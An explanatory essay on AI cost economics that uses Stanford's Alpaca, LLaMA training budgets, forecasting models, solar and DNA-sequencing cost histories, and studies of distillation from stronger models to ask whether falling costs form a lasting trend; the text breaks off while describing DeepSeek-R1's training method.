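# Do falling AI costs show a lasting trend or a one-off gain?

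## Alpaca and what it means for AI to get cheaper

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts a very large collection of text well. Training can use thousands of specialised chips for weeks and cost millions of dollars. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University announced that they had made a usable assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600.

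Other groups published similar figures within weeks. These figures may be part of a continuing trend, in which the cost of a given ability falls year after year, or they may reflect a one-off saving that users keep. They may also reflect a conditional trend, in which costs keep falling only while something else keeps growing, such as spending on frontier models (the most capable models available at a given date). One announcement is not enough to tell which of these applies. However, Alpaca's recipe is public, and so are enough of the accounts behind it to show where the money went and who spent it.

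### The recipe

Alpaca started from a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text. Meta had released four base models, called LLaMA, in February 2023, and the Stanford group used the smallest, LLaMA 7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Base models are awkward to use. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison (2023) gave the example of a user who wants a poem about pandas. The user has to write "Here is a poem about pandas:" and hope that a poem is the most likely continuation. The request "Write me a poem about pandas!" works only after instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions paired with good responses.

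Good examples are expensive when people write them, because someone has to invent varied tasks and solve them. *Self-Instruct* (2022) describes a way to avoid most of that labour. A base model generates tasks and answers from a few samples, and the developer filters the results and trains the same model on them. The Stanford group instead bought its examples from text-davinci-003, a stronger model that OpenAI had already tuned and sold access to. Training one model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher) is called distillation, or imitation in older papers on chat models.

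In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues report starting with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for the Self-Instruct project. They used these as samples in requests to OpenAI's text-davinci-003. According to Willison, who reproduced the prompt, each request included three of the samples, picked at random, and asked the model to continue the list to 20 tasks. The model was also told to vary the verbs, keep each instruction to a sentence or two, and keep each answer under 100 words. The group ended up with 52,000 distinct instructions and their answers, for which OpenAI charged less than $500, or under a cent each. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on this collection for three hours using eight A100s, Nvidia chips that were standard in data centres at the time and cost less than $100 to rent for the job.

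### The evaluation

The five students who developed Alpaca compared it with its teacher model, text-davinci-003, on the test instructions from the Self-Instruct project, which include writing emails and social media posts and working with productivity tools. For each pair of answers, they chose the better one without knowing which model had produced which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

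This is weak evidence that the two systems are equal. With 179 comparisons, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way, so the true preference for Alpaca could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 58%. The judges had also built one of the two systems. The test covered only single requests, not longer conversations, and many of its tasks depend more on fluent prose than on knowledge. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity, and they listed faults in Alpaca. It hallucinated, stating falsehoods fluently, and seemed to do so often even compared with text-davinci-003. Asked for the capital of Tanzania, it named Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. It also produced toxic and stereotyped text, and its answers were short, like those of its teacher model.

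Meta's own measurements are another reason for caution. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the untuned LLaMA 7B scored 35.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, while GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which text-davinci-003 descends, scored 43.9%. Three hours of tuning on 52,000 short answers may have taught the smaller model how to respond, but it is less clear that this could have supplied the missing knowledge. Later researchers tested directly whether such copies match the models they imitate.

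The $600 also did not produce a model that anyone could sell, because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use and OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output to develop competing models. The Stanford group said it had not built adequate safety measures, and it later took its public demonstration offline, citing weak content filters and the cost of hosting.

### The full bill

The largest cost missing from the $600 is that of training the base model, LLaMA 7B. Touvron and colleagues report that this took 82,432 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* lists a price of $2.50 an hour for the same type of chip, an A100, reserved on the platform of MosaicML, which Databricks later bought. At that price, LLaMA 7B cost about $206,000 to train. MosaicML's own training run supports this estimate. It spent about $200,000 training a model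 of the same size on the same amount of text, one trillion tokens, and found the two models similar in quality. Willison's (2023) *Could you train a ChatGPT-beating model for $85,000* gives a lower figure of $82,432, using a rule of thumb of $1 an hour.

The $600 is about 0.3% of the combined cost of the base model and tuning at the higher price, and about 0.7% at the lower price. The gap is even wider in chip time, because tuning took 24 GPU-hours and Meta had spent roughly 3,400 times as many on the base model.

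Even $206,000 pays only for a training run that succeeds on the first attempt. Meta estimated that it had used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop the LLaMA family. That many chips provide about 7.4 million GPU-hours in five months, of which the four final runs used 1.8 million, or 24%. Experiments, failed runs and idle time would make up the other 76%. That share does not look unusual. *A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use*, an article on research by Jacob Morrison and colleagues, attributes 82% of the GPU-hours behind another family of models to development.

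The $600 also leaves out the cost of developing the teacher model, text-davinci-003. The fee of under $500 paid for the model's output, not for any share of its development cost that OpenAI itemised. GPT-3 offers a rough guide to that cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that OpenAI used up about $4 million worth of hardware in developing GPT-3, not counting staff. Across the four models for which the paper estimated staff costs, pay and equity for research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total.

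| Item | Quantity | At $1 per GPU-hour | At $2.50 per GPU-hour | Part of the $600? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from text-davinci-003 | 52,000 | under $500 (OpenAI's fee) | under $500 (OpenAI's fee) | Yes |
| Tuning LLaMA 7B | 24 GPU-hours | $24 | $60 | Yes |
| Training LLaMA 7B | 82,432 GPU-hours | $82,432 | $206,080 | No |
| Developing all LLaMA models, including 7B | about 7.4 million GPU-hours | $7.4 million | $18.4 million | No |
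| Developing GPT-3, hardware only | not stated | about $4 million (separate estimate) | about $4 million (separate estimate) | No |

In 2022, a year before Alpaca, tuning a model already took far less computing than training its base model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives OpenAI's figures in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second kept up for a day. The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units, instruction tuning took 4.9, and a further stage in which the model learned from people's rankings of its answers took 60. The two tuning stages together therefore used less than 2% as much computing as the base model. Compared with OpenAI, the Stanford group mainly saved human labour. OpenAI had employed people to write example answers and rank outputs, and Stanford replaced them with requests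 to an AI model already trained on such people's work.

Whether Alpaca's cost should include the base model depends on the question being asked. A university group that can download LLaMA pays about $600, and so does the next group, because Meta has to train the model only once. Anyone asking what it takes to create such an assistant from scratch has to count Meta's and OpenAI's spending too. The $600 figure also holds only as long as someone supplies suitable base models. Meta at first gave LLaMA only to researchers it approved, but a leak in early March 2023 made it in effect an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. MosaicML wanted a base model that businesses could use legally, so it had to pay the $200,000 to train one.

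A later project gives some idea of what $100 buys when training starts from scratch. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small chat model in four hours on eight H100 chips, the successors of the A100. The model can hold a conversation, and Willison called a sample of its output "almost coherent".

### Three distinctions

"AI is getting cheaper" can mean several things, and some of them can be true while others are false.

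A developer pays for training once, whereas inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, costs money with every token. Developers can spend more on training to make inference cheaper, as Meta did with LLaMA. The standard advice at the time was to choose the model size that performs best for a fixed amount of training compute, which for one such budget meant 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Touvron and colleagues instead trained their smallest model, LLaMA 7B, on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving. Training compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so this run took about three and a half times as much compute as the recommended one, but the resulting model needs about 30% less compute per token when it runs. Enthusiasts lowered the running cost further by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank LLaMA 7B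 from about 13 gigabytes to 4 and let it run on a laptop, though Willison had seen no sound comparison of quality before and after.

A developer's cost differs from a customer's price. Alpaca's $600 is the sum of two prices, what OpenAI charged for output and what a cloud company charged for chips. A price may include a profit or be set at a loss, and competition can lower it even if the seller's cost doesn't change. Cottier and colleagues found that training cost estimates based on cloud rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on what developers pay for their own hardware and electricity. The developer's cost also depends on what is counted. For GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model of March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million for the hardware and energy used up in the final training run, $90 million for the hardware used up over the whole of development,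 and $800 million for buying the chips and servers.

The cost of a fixed ability differs from the cost of the best ability available. The fixed-capability cost is the cheapest cost, at a given date, of reaching a stated level of performance, either for training or for running. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of it for training. Let *i* be the money invested, *H* the function that converts money into operations at current chip prices, and *A* the function that converts operations into performance with current methods. Performance is then

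*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

Both functions improve with time. As they do, the fixed-capability cost of *p*, which is the smallest *i* that still reaches *p*, falls. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements let an unchanged budget reach a higher *p*, which they call the performance effect. Their example of the access effect is a program that classifies photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test, ImageNet. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. Chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, a factor of 4 over the period, and better methods halved the operations required every nine months, a factor of about 40. The two components multiply to 160, which roughly accounts for the fall.

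A similar calculation for language models gives a roughly 14-fold fall in training costs in under three years, including the full cost of the base model. That is a large fall, but far smaller than the several-thousand-fold fall found by comparing Alpaca's $600 with GPT-3's millions. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and in 2022 MosaicML claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, as Pilz and colleagues report. In February 2023, LLaMA 13B, the second smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks after 135,168 GPU-hours of training, or about $338,000 at $2.50 an hour. The comparison between GPT-3 and LLaMA is loose, since the prices come from different sellers and benchmarks capture only part of what a model can do.

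The best models became more expensive to train, even as matching the abilities of 2020 models became much cheaper. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most computing-intensive training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023.

### What observers concluded in 2023

Commentators at the time mostly agreed that Alpaca mattered. They disagreed, often without remarking on it, about why costs would go on falling.

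Willison came closest to a full account of the cost. Four days after the release, he added the cost of training LLaMA 7B to that of the tuning and concluded that a capable model now cost about $85,000, which many more organisations could afford than the $2 million or more for earlier models. He labelled this "wild speculation". He also expected the figure to drop further because Nvidia was claiming that its new H100 would perform up to 30 times better than the A100. Savings from better hardware would reach everyone who trains a model, whether or not they have a teacher model to copy.

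In a thread posted on 14 March and partly reproduced in The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a company selling wide access to its model is "giving away your business crown jewels", because competitors can collect the output and nearly clone the model without the labour of assembling a tuning dataset. He thought contract terms would help little, because even if a court enforced them, which nobody had yet tried, the copies would circulate on file-sharing networks. Alpaca's costs support his point about tuning data, which OpenAI used human labour to produce and Stanford produced for less than $500. But a competitor still has to train or obtain a base model, and this kind of saving can recur only when someone sells access to a better teacher model.

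The boldest conclusion came from Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer whom Fortune (2023) identified as the writer of an internal memo of early April 2023 titled "We Have No Moat". A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The sums are not comparable, because $100 is the price of tuning a model that someone else has trained, while $10 million looks like the price of training one. Including the base model raises the cost of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to about $338,000, which reduces the ratio from 100,000 to about 30. The models also differed in ability. Before tuning, LLaMA 13B scored 46.9% on MMLU, while Google's 540-billion-parameter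 PaLM scored 69.3%.

Sernau did suggest how the savings might continue. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains a much smaller set of numbers that modify them, which cuts the size of an update by a factor of up to several thousand. Updates can be stacked, so different groups can add instruction-following, dialogue and reasoning without anyone paying for another full training run. He predicted that small models with many such improvements would overtake large ones. His evidence covered a few weeks and included the models Vicuna and Koala. Vicuna cost $300 to train, and its makers rated it level with Google's chatbot by a method that Sernau himself called suspect. Koala cost $100, and users preferred it to ChatGPT, or rated the two equal, in more than half of comparisons. Most of this work built on LLaMA and, according to the memo, began with the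 leak. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the memo, said in a preface that it disagreed, as did the other researchers it had asked.

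## How a lasting trend differs from a single drop

Commentators in 2023 had different reasons for expecting AI to get cheaper, which lead to different forecasts. Better chips and methods might lower costs year after year. Copying a stronger model by buying its answers might cut the cost once, or it might keep cutting it as long as someone funds better models to copy. A short equation can express each of these three hypotheses about the fixed-capability cost.

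Let *c*(*t*) be the natural logarithm of the fixed-capability cost *t* years after some starting date, and *c*₀ its value at the start. Equal percentage falls in cost lower *c* by equal amounts, so halving the cost always lowers *c* by about 0.69.

Under a lasting trend, the cost falls at a constant rate *g*, whatever else happens:

*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ − *gt*.

Under a one-off drop, the cost falls by *d* at some date *T*. Users keep the saving, but no other follows:

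*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ before *T*, and *c*(*t*) = *c*₀ − *d* from *T* onwards.

Under a conditional trend, the cost falls only while something else grows, here the spending on frontier models. Let *s*(*t*) be the logarithm of the highest yearly spending so far, and let *b* express how strongly costs respond to it:

*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ − *b*[*s*(*t*) − *s*(0)].

The equation uses the highest spending so far because developers do not forget their methods when budgets shrink. When spending is cut, costs stop falling but do not rise again.

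Suppose that training a model of some fixed ability costs $1,000,000, and a year later it costs $250,000. This fits a lasting trend with *g* = 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), a one-off drop with *d* = 1.39, or, if frontier spending doubled during the year, a conditional trend with *b* = 2. Suppose frontier spending then doubles again in the second year and stalls after that.

| Year | Lasting trend | One-off drop | Conditional trend |
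|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $62,500 | $250,000 | $62,500 |
| 3 | $15,625 | $250,000 | $62,500 |

The one-off drop differs from the other two patterns by the second year. The lasting and conditional trends start to differ only in the third year, and only because spending stalled. If spending had kept growing at a steady rate *r*, the conditional trend would have been *c*(*t*) = *c*₀ − *brt*, which is a lasting trend with *g* equal to *br*. We therefore can't distinguish these two trends using cost data from a period of steady spending growth, however much data we have.

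Alpaca provides only one change in cost. It shows that a group with a base model and a paid-for teacher could make a usable assistant cheaply, and that others could do the same. It can't show whether another drop will follow, because each equation contains a number (*g*, *d* or *b*) that can be chosen to fit a single change. Part of the saving came from using a stronger model's answers, which is a reason to take the conditional trend seriously but doesn't establish a rate. The invented example also assumes a fixed ability, while the Stanford group established only roughly what Alpaca could do.

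### What each hypothesis predicts

Other kinds of evidence can help where a short cost record cannot.

| Question | Lasting trend | One-off drop | Conditional trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do costs drop again at new levels of ability? | Yes, at each level | No | Yes, while frontier spending grows |
| Do costs drop without a stronger teacher? | Yes | Only if the drop had another cause | Not if copying is the cause |
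| Do cheap models do as well on unseen tests? | Yes, at every date | Yes for the original drop, no for later apparent ones | Yes while spending grows, though copies may be weaker on tasks the teacher did not demonstrate |
| Do costs keep falling when frontier spending stalls? | Yes | No | No |

The main test of whether a price drop was a one-off is whether prices fall again at new levels of ability. If copying saved money only once, developers now use it routinely, so a new ability will arrive at a price that already includes the saving and stay at about that price.

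If costs also fall for developers who never use a stronger model's output, copying can't be the only cause. The trend could still be conditional on frontier spending, because that spending can also lower other developers' costs through published methods, better chips and staff who change jobs.

Testing models on unseen questions checks whether a drop happened at all. Questions from public tests often end up in training data, so a small model can score well on them without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The cost of reaching that score has then fallen without any drop in the cost of the ability.

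A stall in frontier spending would show most clearly whether the trend is lasting or conditional on spending growth. Researchers cannot arrange a stall, and none occurred in the years Cottier and colleagues studied, when the cost of the largest training runs rose steeply. Uneven growth in spending is a partial substitute. AI costs should fall faster after years of rapid spending growth if the trend is conditional, but not if it is lasting.

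### Noticing only the striking cases

Cheap models make headlines because they are cheap, but nobody announces that an assistant cost as much this year as last year. Anyone who relies on headlines will therefore overestimate how large and how frequent the drops in cost are.

The definition of fixed-capability cost makes this worse, because it uses only the cheapest case at each date. Suppose the true cost of some ability is always $100,000, but reported figures contain errors because groups leave out expenses or get lucky on a test. If the errors in the logarithm of cost are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical figure is wrong by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The lowest figure will typically be about $46,000 if ten groups report and about $29,000 if a hundred do, a fall of 38% caused only by more groups taking part.

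Studies of other technologies have a similar problem. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. They wanted to study technologies that improve, so they dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A reader who saw only the remaining 53 might conclude that every technology gets cheaper. Studies of AI costs can guard against this error by choosing the level of ability and the dates in advance, and recording the lowest cost at each date even when it hasn't changed.

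### A trend made of one-off improvements

A lasting trend does not require any single method to go on improving. If the *i*-th invention lowers the logarithm of cost by *dᵢ*, then

*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ − (the sum of all *dᵢ* made by time *t*).

Each invention lowers the cost *c* once, by *d*. If an average of λ inventions arrive each year, these one-off drops add up to a trend, with *c* falling by an average of λ*d* per year.

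For the trend to last, new inventions have to keep coming, and each has to remove a similar proportion of the remaining cost. They also have to cut different waste, because the savings from two methods that eliminate the same waste do not multiply. If each saving is half as large as the one before on a logarithmic scale, the total fall has a limit. For example, savings of 4-fold, 2-fold, 1.4-fold and so on never combine to more than a 16-fold fall, although the first two or three would look like the start of a lasting trend.

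A trend is also less smooth when it comes from a few large inventions rather than many small ones, and it can look like a one-off drop for several years. Suppose inventions that each halve the cost arrive at random, once a year on average. More than a third of years will then pass without any fall, and the yearly change in *c* will average −0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.69. If ten smaller inventions a year produce the same average fall, the standard deviation is only 0.22.

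### Forecasting from a short record

Farmer and Lafond's model allows for such unevenness. It treats the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*yₜ* = *yₜ*₋₁ + μ + *nₜ*.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shock *nₜ* is a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Shocks have permanent effects, so a lucky year lowers the cost in later years too. A one-off drop is a random walk with no drift and one very large shock, whereas a lasting trend is a random walk with negative drift. A single year's change is the sum of drift and shock, so we can't tell from that change alone how much came from each.

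A forecaster with a record of *m* yearly changes estimates the drift as their average. This equals the difference between the last and first values of *y*, divided by *m*, so the values in between make no difference to it. The forecaster then extends the line τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks accumulate, which adds τσ² to the variance of the error.
- The estimated drift is itself off, with variance σ²/*m*. The mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²σ²/*m*.

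The two errors are independent and their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is

σ√(τ + τ²/*m*).

The part due to the estimated drift is larger than the part due to new shocks when the forecast period, τ, is longer than the period covered by the record, *m*.

Suppose the cost of some ability fell from $1,000,000 to $125,000 over three years, so that *m* is 3 and the cost halved each year on average. Let σ be 0.5, which is close to the 0.55 that Farmer and Lafond's data suggest for so fast a decline. They found that technologies whose costs fall faster also tend to have larger shocks. One year ahead, the central forecast is $62,500, with a 95% range from about $20,000 to $194,000. Three years ahead, it is $15,625, but the standard deviation has grown to 0.5 × √6, or 1.22, and the range runs from about $1,400 to $172,000. Because the upper end is above the current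 cost of $125,000, the forecaster cannot rule out at the 95% level that the cost will be no lower in three years, even though it has halved each year on average.

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows σ. If the forecaster has to estimate σ from the same three changes, and the estimate happens to be 0.5, the forecast error follows a Student *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. The three-year range then widens from a factor of 11 either side of the central forecast to a factor of nearly 200. With a known σ of 0.5, lengthening the record from three yearly changes to 15 narrows the range five years ahead from a factor of 36 either side to about 13.

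Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with recorded costs. They made over 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon τ roughly as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what the simple model implies. The main reason seems to be that shocks are correlated, so one good year tends to follow another. Longer records gave better forecasts, as expected if drift stays fairly constant. But the tests covered only technologies that had improved over the whole record, so they provide little evidence about how often an early fall turns out to be a one-off.

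### Solar modules and DNA sequencing

Solar panels have one of the longest records of falling cost. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a 2,330-fold fall. From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year.

Solar module prices decline steadily only over decades. Farmer and Lafond estimated an annual drift (μ) of −0.10 and a standard deviation (σ) of 0.15, so the price should rise in about one year in four. A forecaster needs about (2σ/μ)² years of data for the drift to be two standard errors from zero, which for solar is nine years. Three years of data would not have been enough to distinguish solar's trend from chance. The full record was long enough for Farmer and Lafond to estimate only about a 5% probability that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Solar costs have since kept falling. PV Tech's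 *IRENA*, an article on figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency, reports a 90% fall since 2010 in the cost of solar electricity, which includes installation and other equipment as well as modules.

Solar costs are also easy to measure, because a watt in 1980 is the same as a watt today. Farmer and Lafond contrast electricity with television sets, which have improved so much that a price series no longer follows the same product. The cost of an AI ability is also hard to track over time unless the test for that ability stays fixed.

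DNA sequencing, which means reading the chemical letters in a genome, became cheaper much faster and far less evenly. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked costs at the centres it funded from 2001 to 2022. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the cost of a megabase (a million letters) and the centres' total output. The rates below are calculated from its figures, which are rounded for the later years.

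| Period | Cost per megabase | Average fall per year | Average fall per doubling of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $5,292 to $397 | 35% | 40% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $397 to $0.09 | 88% | 58% |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $0.09 to $0.05 | 15% | 26% |
| April to July 2015 | $0.05 to $0.015 | 70% in three months | 94% |
| July 2015 to November 2018 | $0.015 to $0.015 | none | none |
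| November 2018 to May 2022 | $0.015 to $0.006 | 23% | 64% |

Over the whole period, the cost of sequencing halved about once a year on average, but it did not fall at close to that rate in any of these stretches. The first sharp drop began when the centres replaced machines based on the Sanger method, which the Human Genome Project had used, with a new generation that read many short fragments in parallel. Wetterstrand and LoTempio link the second sharp drop, in 2015, to Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a system that used much the same chemistry but ran many instruments side by side. The trend in sequencing is therefore a series of one-off improvements, with years of little progress between some of them.

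Extrapolating from the year with the steepest fall would have produced a forecast that was far too low. Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of sequencing a megabase of DNA fell 104-fold. Three more years at that rate would have brought it to a few millionths of a dollar, but the actual cost in October 2011 was about 27,000 times higher. Forecasts based on a longer record were also poor. From data for 2001 to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.84 and a σ of 0.83. These values give a central forecast of an 830-fold fall over the next eight years, but the actual fall by late 2021 was about 10-fold. That is within the formula's 95% range, which runs from a 2-fold to a 300,000-fold fall.

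The size of the 2008 drop also depends on what is held fixed. The new machines produced shorter fragments, so the centres had to read each part of a genome 30 times instead of six. NHGRI's estimate of the cost per genome, which adjusts for this, fell 21-fold in the year to October 2008, not 104-fold. NHGRI's figures leave out the cost of developing new technology and of most later analysis. From 2008 they also assume that a reference genome already exists to guide the assembly of the fragments. Wetterstrand and LoTempio point out that the expensive first genome made the cheap later ones possible, much as LLaMA and text-davinci-003 made Alpaca possible.

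NHGRI's official series ends in 2022, at a cost per megabase equivalent to about $540 a genome. Front Line Genomics reports that by 2024 Illumina claimed a cost of as little as $200. A manufacturer's claim is not directly comparable with NHGRI's figures, but it suggests that costs kept falling after 2022.

### Time or production

Time may not be what lowers costs. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law extends this to other products. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, write it as

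*yₜ* = *y*₀ + ω*xₜ*,

where *y* is again the logarithm of cost, *x* is the logarithm of cumulative production, and ω is negative when experience lowers cost. For solar modules, Our World in Data (2024) puts the fall at around 20% per doubling of cumulative capacity, which corresponds to an ω of −0.32.

If *x* grows by a constant amount *r* each year, Wright's law becomes a time trend with drift μ = ω*r*, so the two are hard to tell apart, just as lasting and conditional trends are. Lafond and colleagues found that the two approaches forecast about equally well for 51 products and technologies, because cumulative production usually grows at a fairly constant rate. The separate effect of production growth can't be estimated with much precision unless that growth fluctuates.

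Whether costs fall with time or with production matters when someone might change production. If production lowers the cost of solar modules, a government that buys them early makes them cheaper for everyone later. If the cost falls with time regardless, the government could wait and pay less. Forecasters need to settle this question to predict what happens after a policy or budget changes, but not if they assume business as usual.

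Lafond and colleagues also warn that lower prices can raise production, rather than the reverse, because people buy more. In sequencing, for example, NHGRI's yearly budget for sequencing centres fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, while the centres' yearly output grew more than 100,000-fold because sequencing had become cheaper. The fall in cost with each doubling of their output was also far from constant, ranging from zero to 94%, although these centres account for only part of the world's sequencing. Lafond and colleagues cite other research in which technologies improved markedly without much growth in production. However, an earlier study by Stephan Alberth found that experience predicted costs far better than time did.

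A conditional trend in AI resembles Wright's law, with frontier spending in place of production, but the two differ once spending stops growing. The conditional trend depends on the highest yearly spending to date, so costs stop falling as soon as spending levels off. Wright's law uses cumulative spending, which keeps rising as long as anyone spends anything. If cumulative spending has doubled every year and yearly spending then levels off, the next doubling takes two years, the one after it four, and the one after that eight. Under Wright's law, costs would keep falling, but more and more slowly, and it could take several years of flat spending to distinguish this from a lasting trend.

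## Training a cheap model on a stronger model's output

Savings like Alpaca's can recur only if each new teacher model can improve the student model and developers can get access to the teacher. In 2023, researchers measured this improvement with chat assistants, and since 2025 they have measured it with models that reason at length before they answer.

### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced knowledge distillation in 2015. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) summarises their method, in which a small student network learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher system assigns to every possible answer. For example, a teacher that labels photographs might give one picture a 90% chance of showing a dog, 9% a wolf and 0.01% a lorry. Unlike the label "dog" alone, these probabilities contain information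 about which things look alike. Boix-Adsera later proved that a student can need fewer examples when it learns from a teacher than when it learns from raw labels.

For a language model, the possible answers are the tokens that could come next. Let *hₜ* be the prompt and the answer up to position *t*, *q*(*v* | *hₜ*) the teacher's probability that the next token is *v*, and *p*(*v* | *hₜ*) the student's. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

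−Σₜ Σᵥ *q*(*v* | *hₜ*) log *p*(*v* | *hₜ*),

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Companies that sell access to a model usually hide these probabilities, so a customer sees only *yₜ*, the token that the teacher picked. The expression then shrinks to

−Σₜ log *p*(*yₜ* | *hₜ*),

the ordinary objective for training a model on text, applied only to the answers.

The developer first chooses prompts that cover what the student should learn. These prompts may come from existing collections, from real users or, as with Alpaca, from a model. The teacher answers each prompt, ideally showing its working. The developer then filters out bad answers, for example by checking the results of maths problems, and trains the student on the rest. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the developer uses the teacher's probabilities to score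 each token, so the student learns to correct its own mistakes.

Distillation is cheap because it reuses a stronger model's answers. A developer who wants a new behaviour would otherwise have to find out what good answers look like, by paying people to write and rank them or by having a model attempt the same problems many times. The stronger model's developer has already done this, so the cheaper model's developer doesn't pay for the failed attempts.

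### Imitating ChatGPT

Early copies such as Alpaca seemed to match their teachers, but the evidence came mostly from people reading short answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran the first serious test of whether the copies had their teacher's abilities as well as its style. They tuned three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion), using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. For broad imitation of ChatGPT, they gathered output that was already public: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

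About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The prompts excluded programming and languages other than English, which the workers could not judge reliably.

The copies did much worse on standard tests. One of these, Natural Questions, tests knowledge of the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 31 on it.

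| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

After training on a broad set of the stronger model's outputs, the 13-billion-parameter model scored less than half as high as the stronger model it had seemed to match, and lower than it had scored before the training. Adding more of this data did not help, and the imitating models did not improve on tests of programming or general knowledge either.

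The crowd workers had mostly responded to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the copy trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT contained a list in 83% of these cases. Training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. One copy explained a technical point in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

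Targeted imitation worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in the Natural Questions benchmark. Training LLaMA 13B on them closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT on that benchmark. Copying one narrow ability is therefore feasible, but copying all of ChatGPT's abilities this way would take an enormous and varied set of answers.

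Gudibande and colleagues concluded that improving the base model helps more than adding imitation data. A larger base model raised both crowd ratings and test scores, whereas additional imitation data raised neither. They argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that tuning teaches it to draw on that knowledge. The largest imitation set was tiny compared with the trillion tokens Meta used to train LLaMA 7B. Tuning a model on facts it lacks may also do harm by training it to guess.

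The experiments used only simple ways of collecting data and treated model size as a proxy for quality, so the results do not rule out better methods. But they fit a one-off drop in cost well. A developer with a good base model can cheaply copy a chatbot's style and instruction-following, and a second batch of answers from the same chatbot adds almost nothing.

### Copying the working as well as the answer

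Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, checking and revising it as they go. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 but kept its method secret. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a method for making one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and also released a set of cheap models trained on R1's output.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model writes 16 answers to each question. Answer *i* earns a reward *rᵢ*, mainly for a correct result, and its weight in training is

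*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

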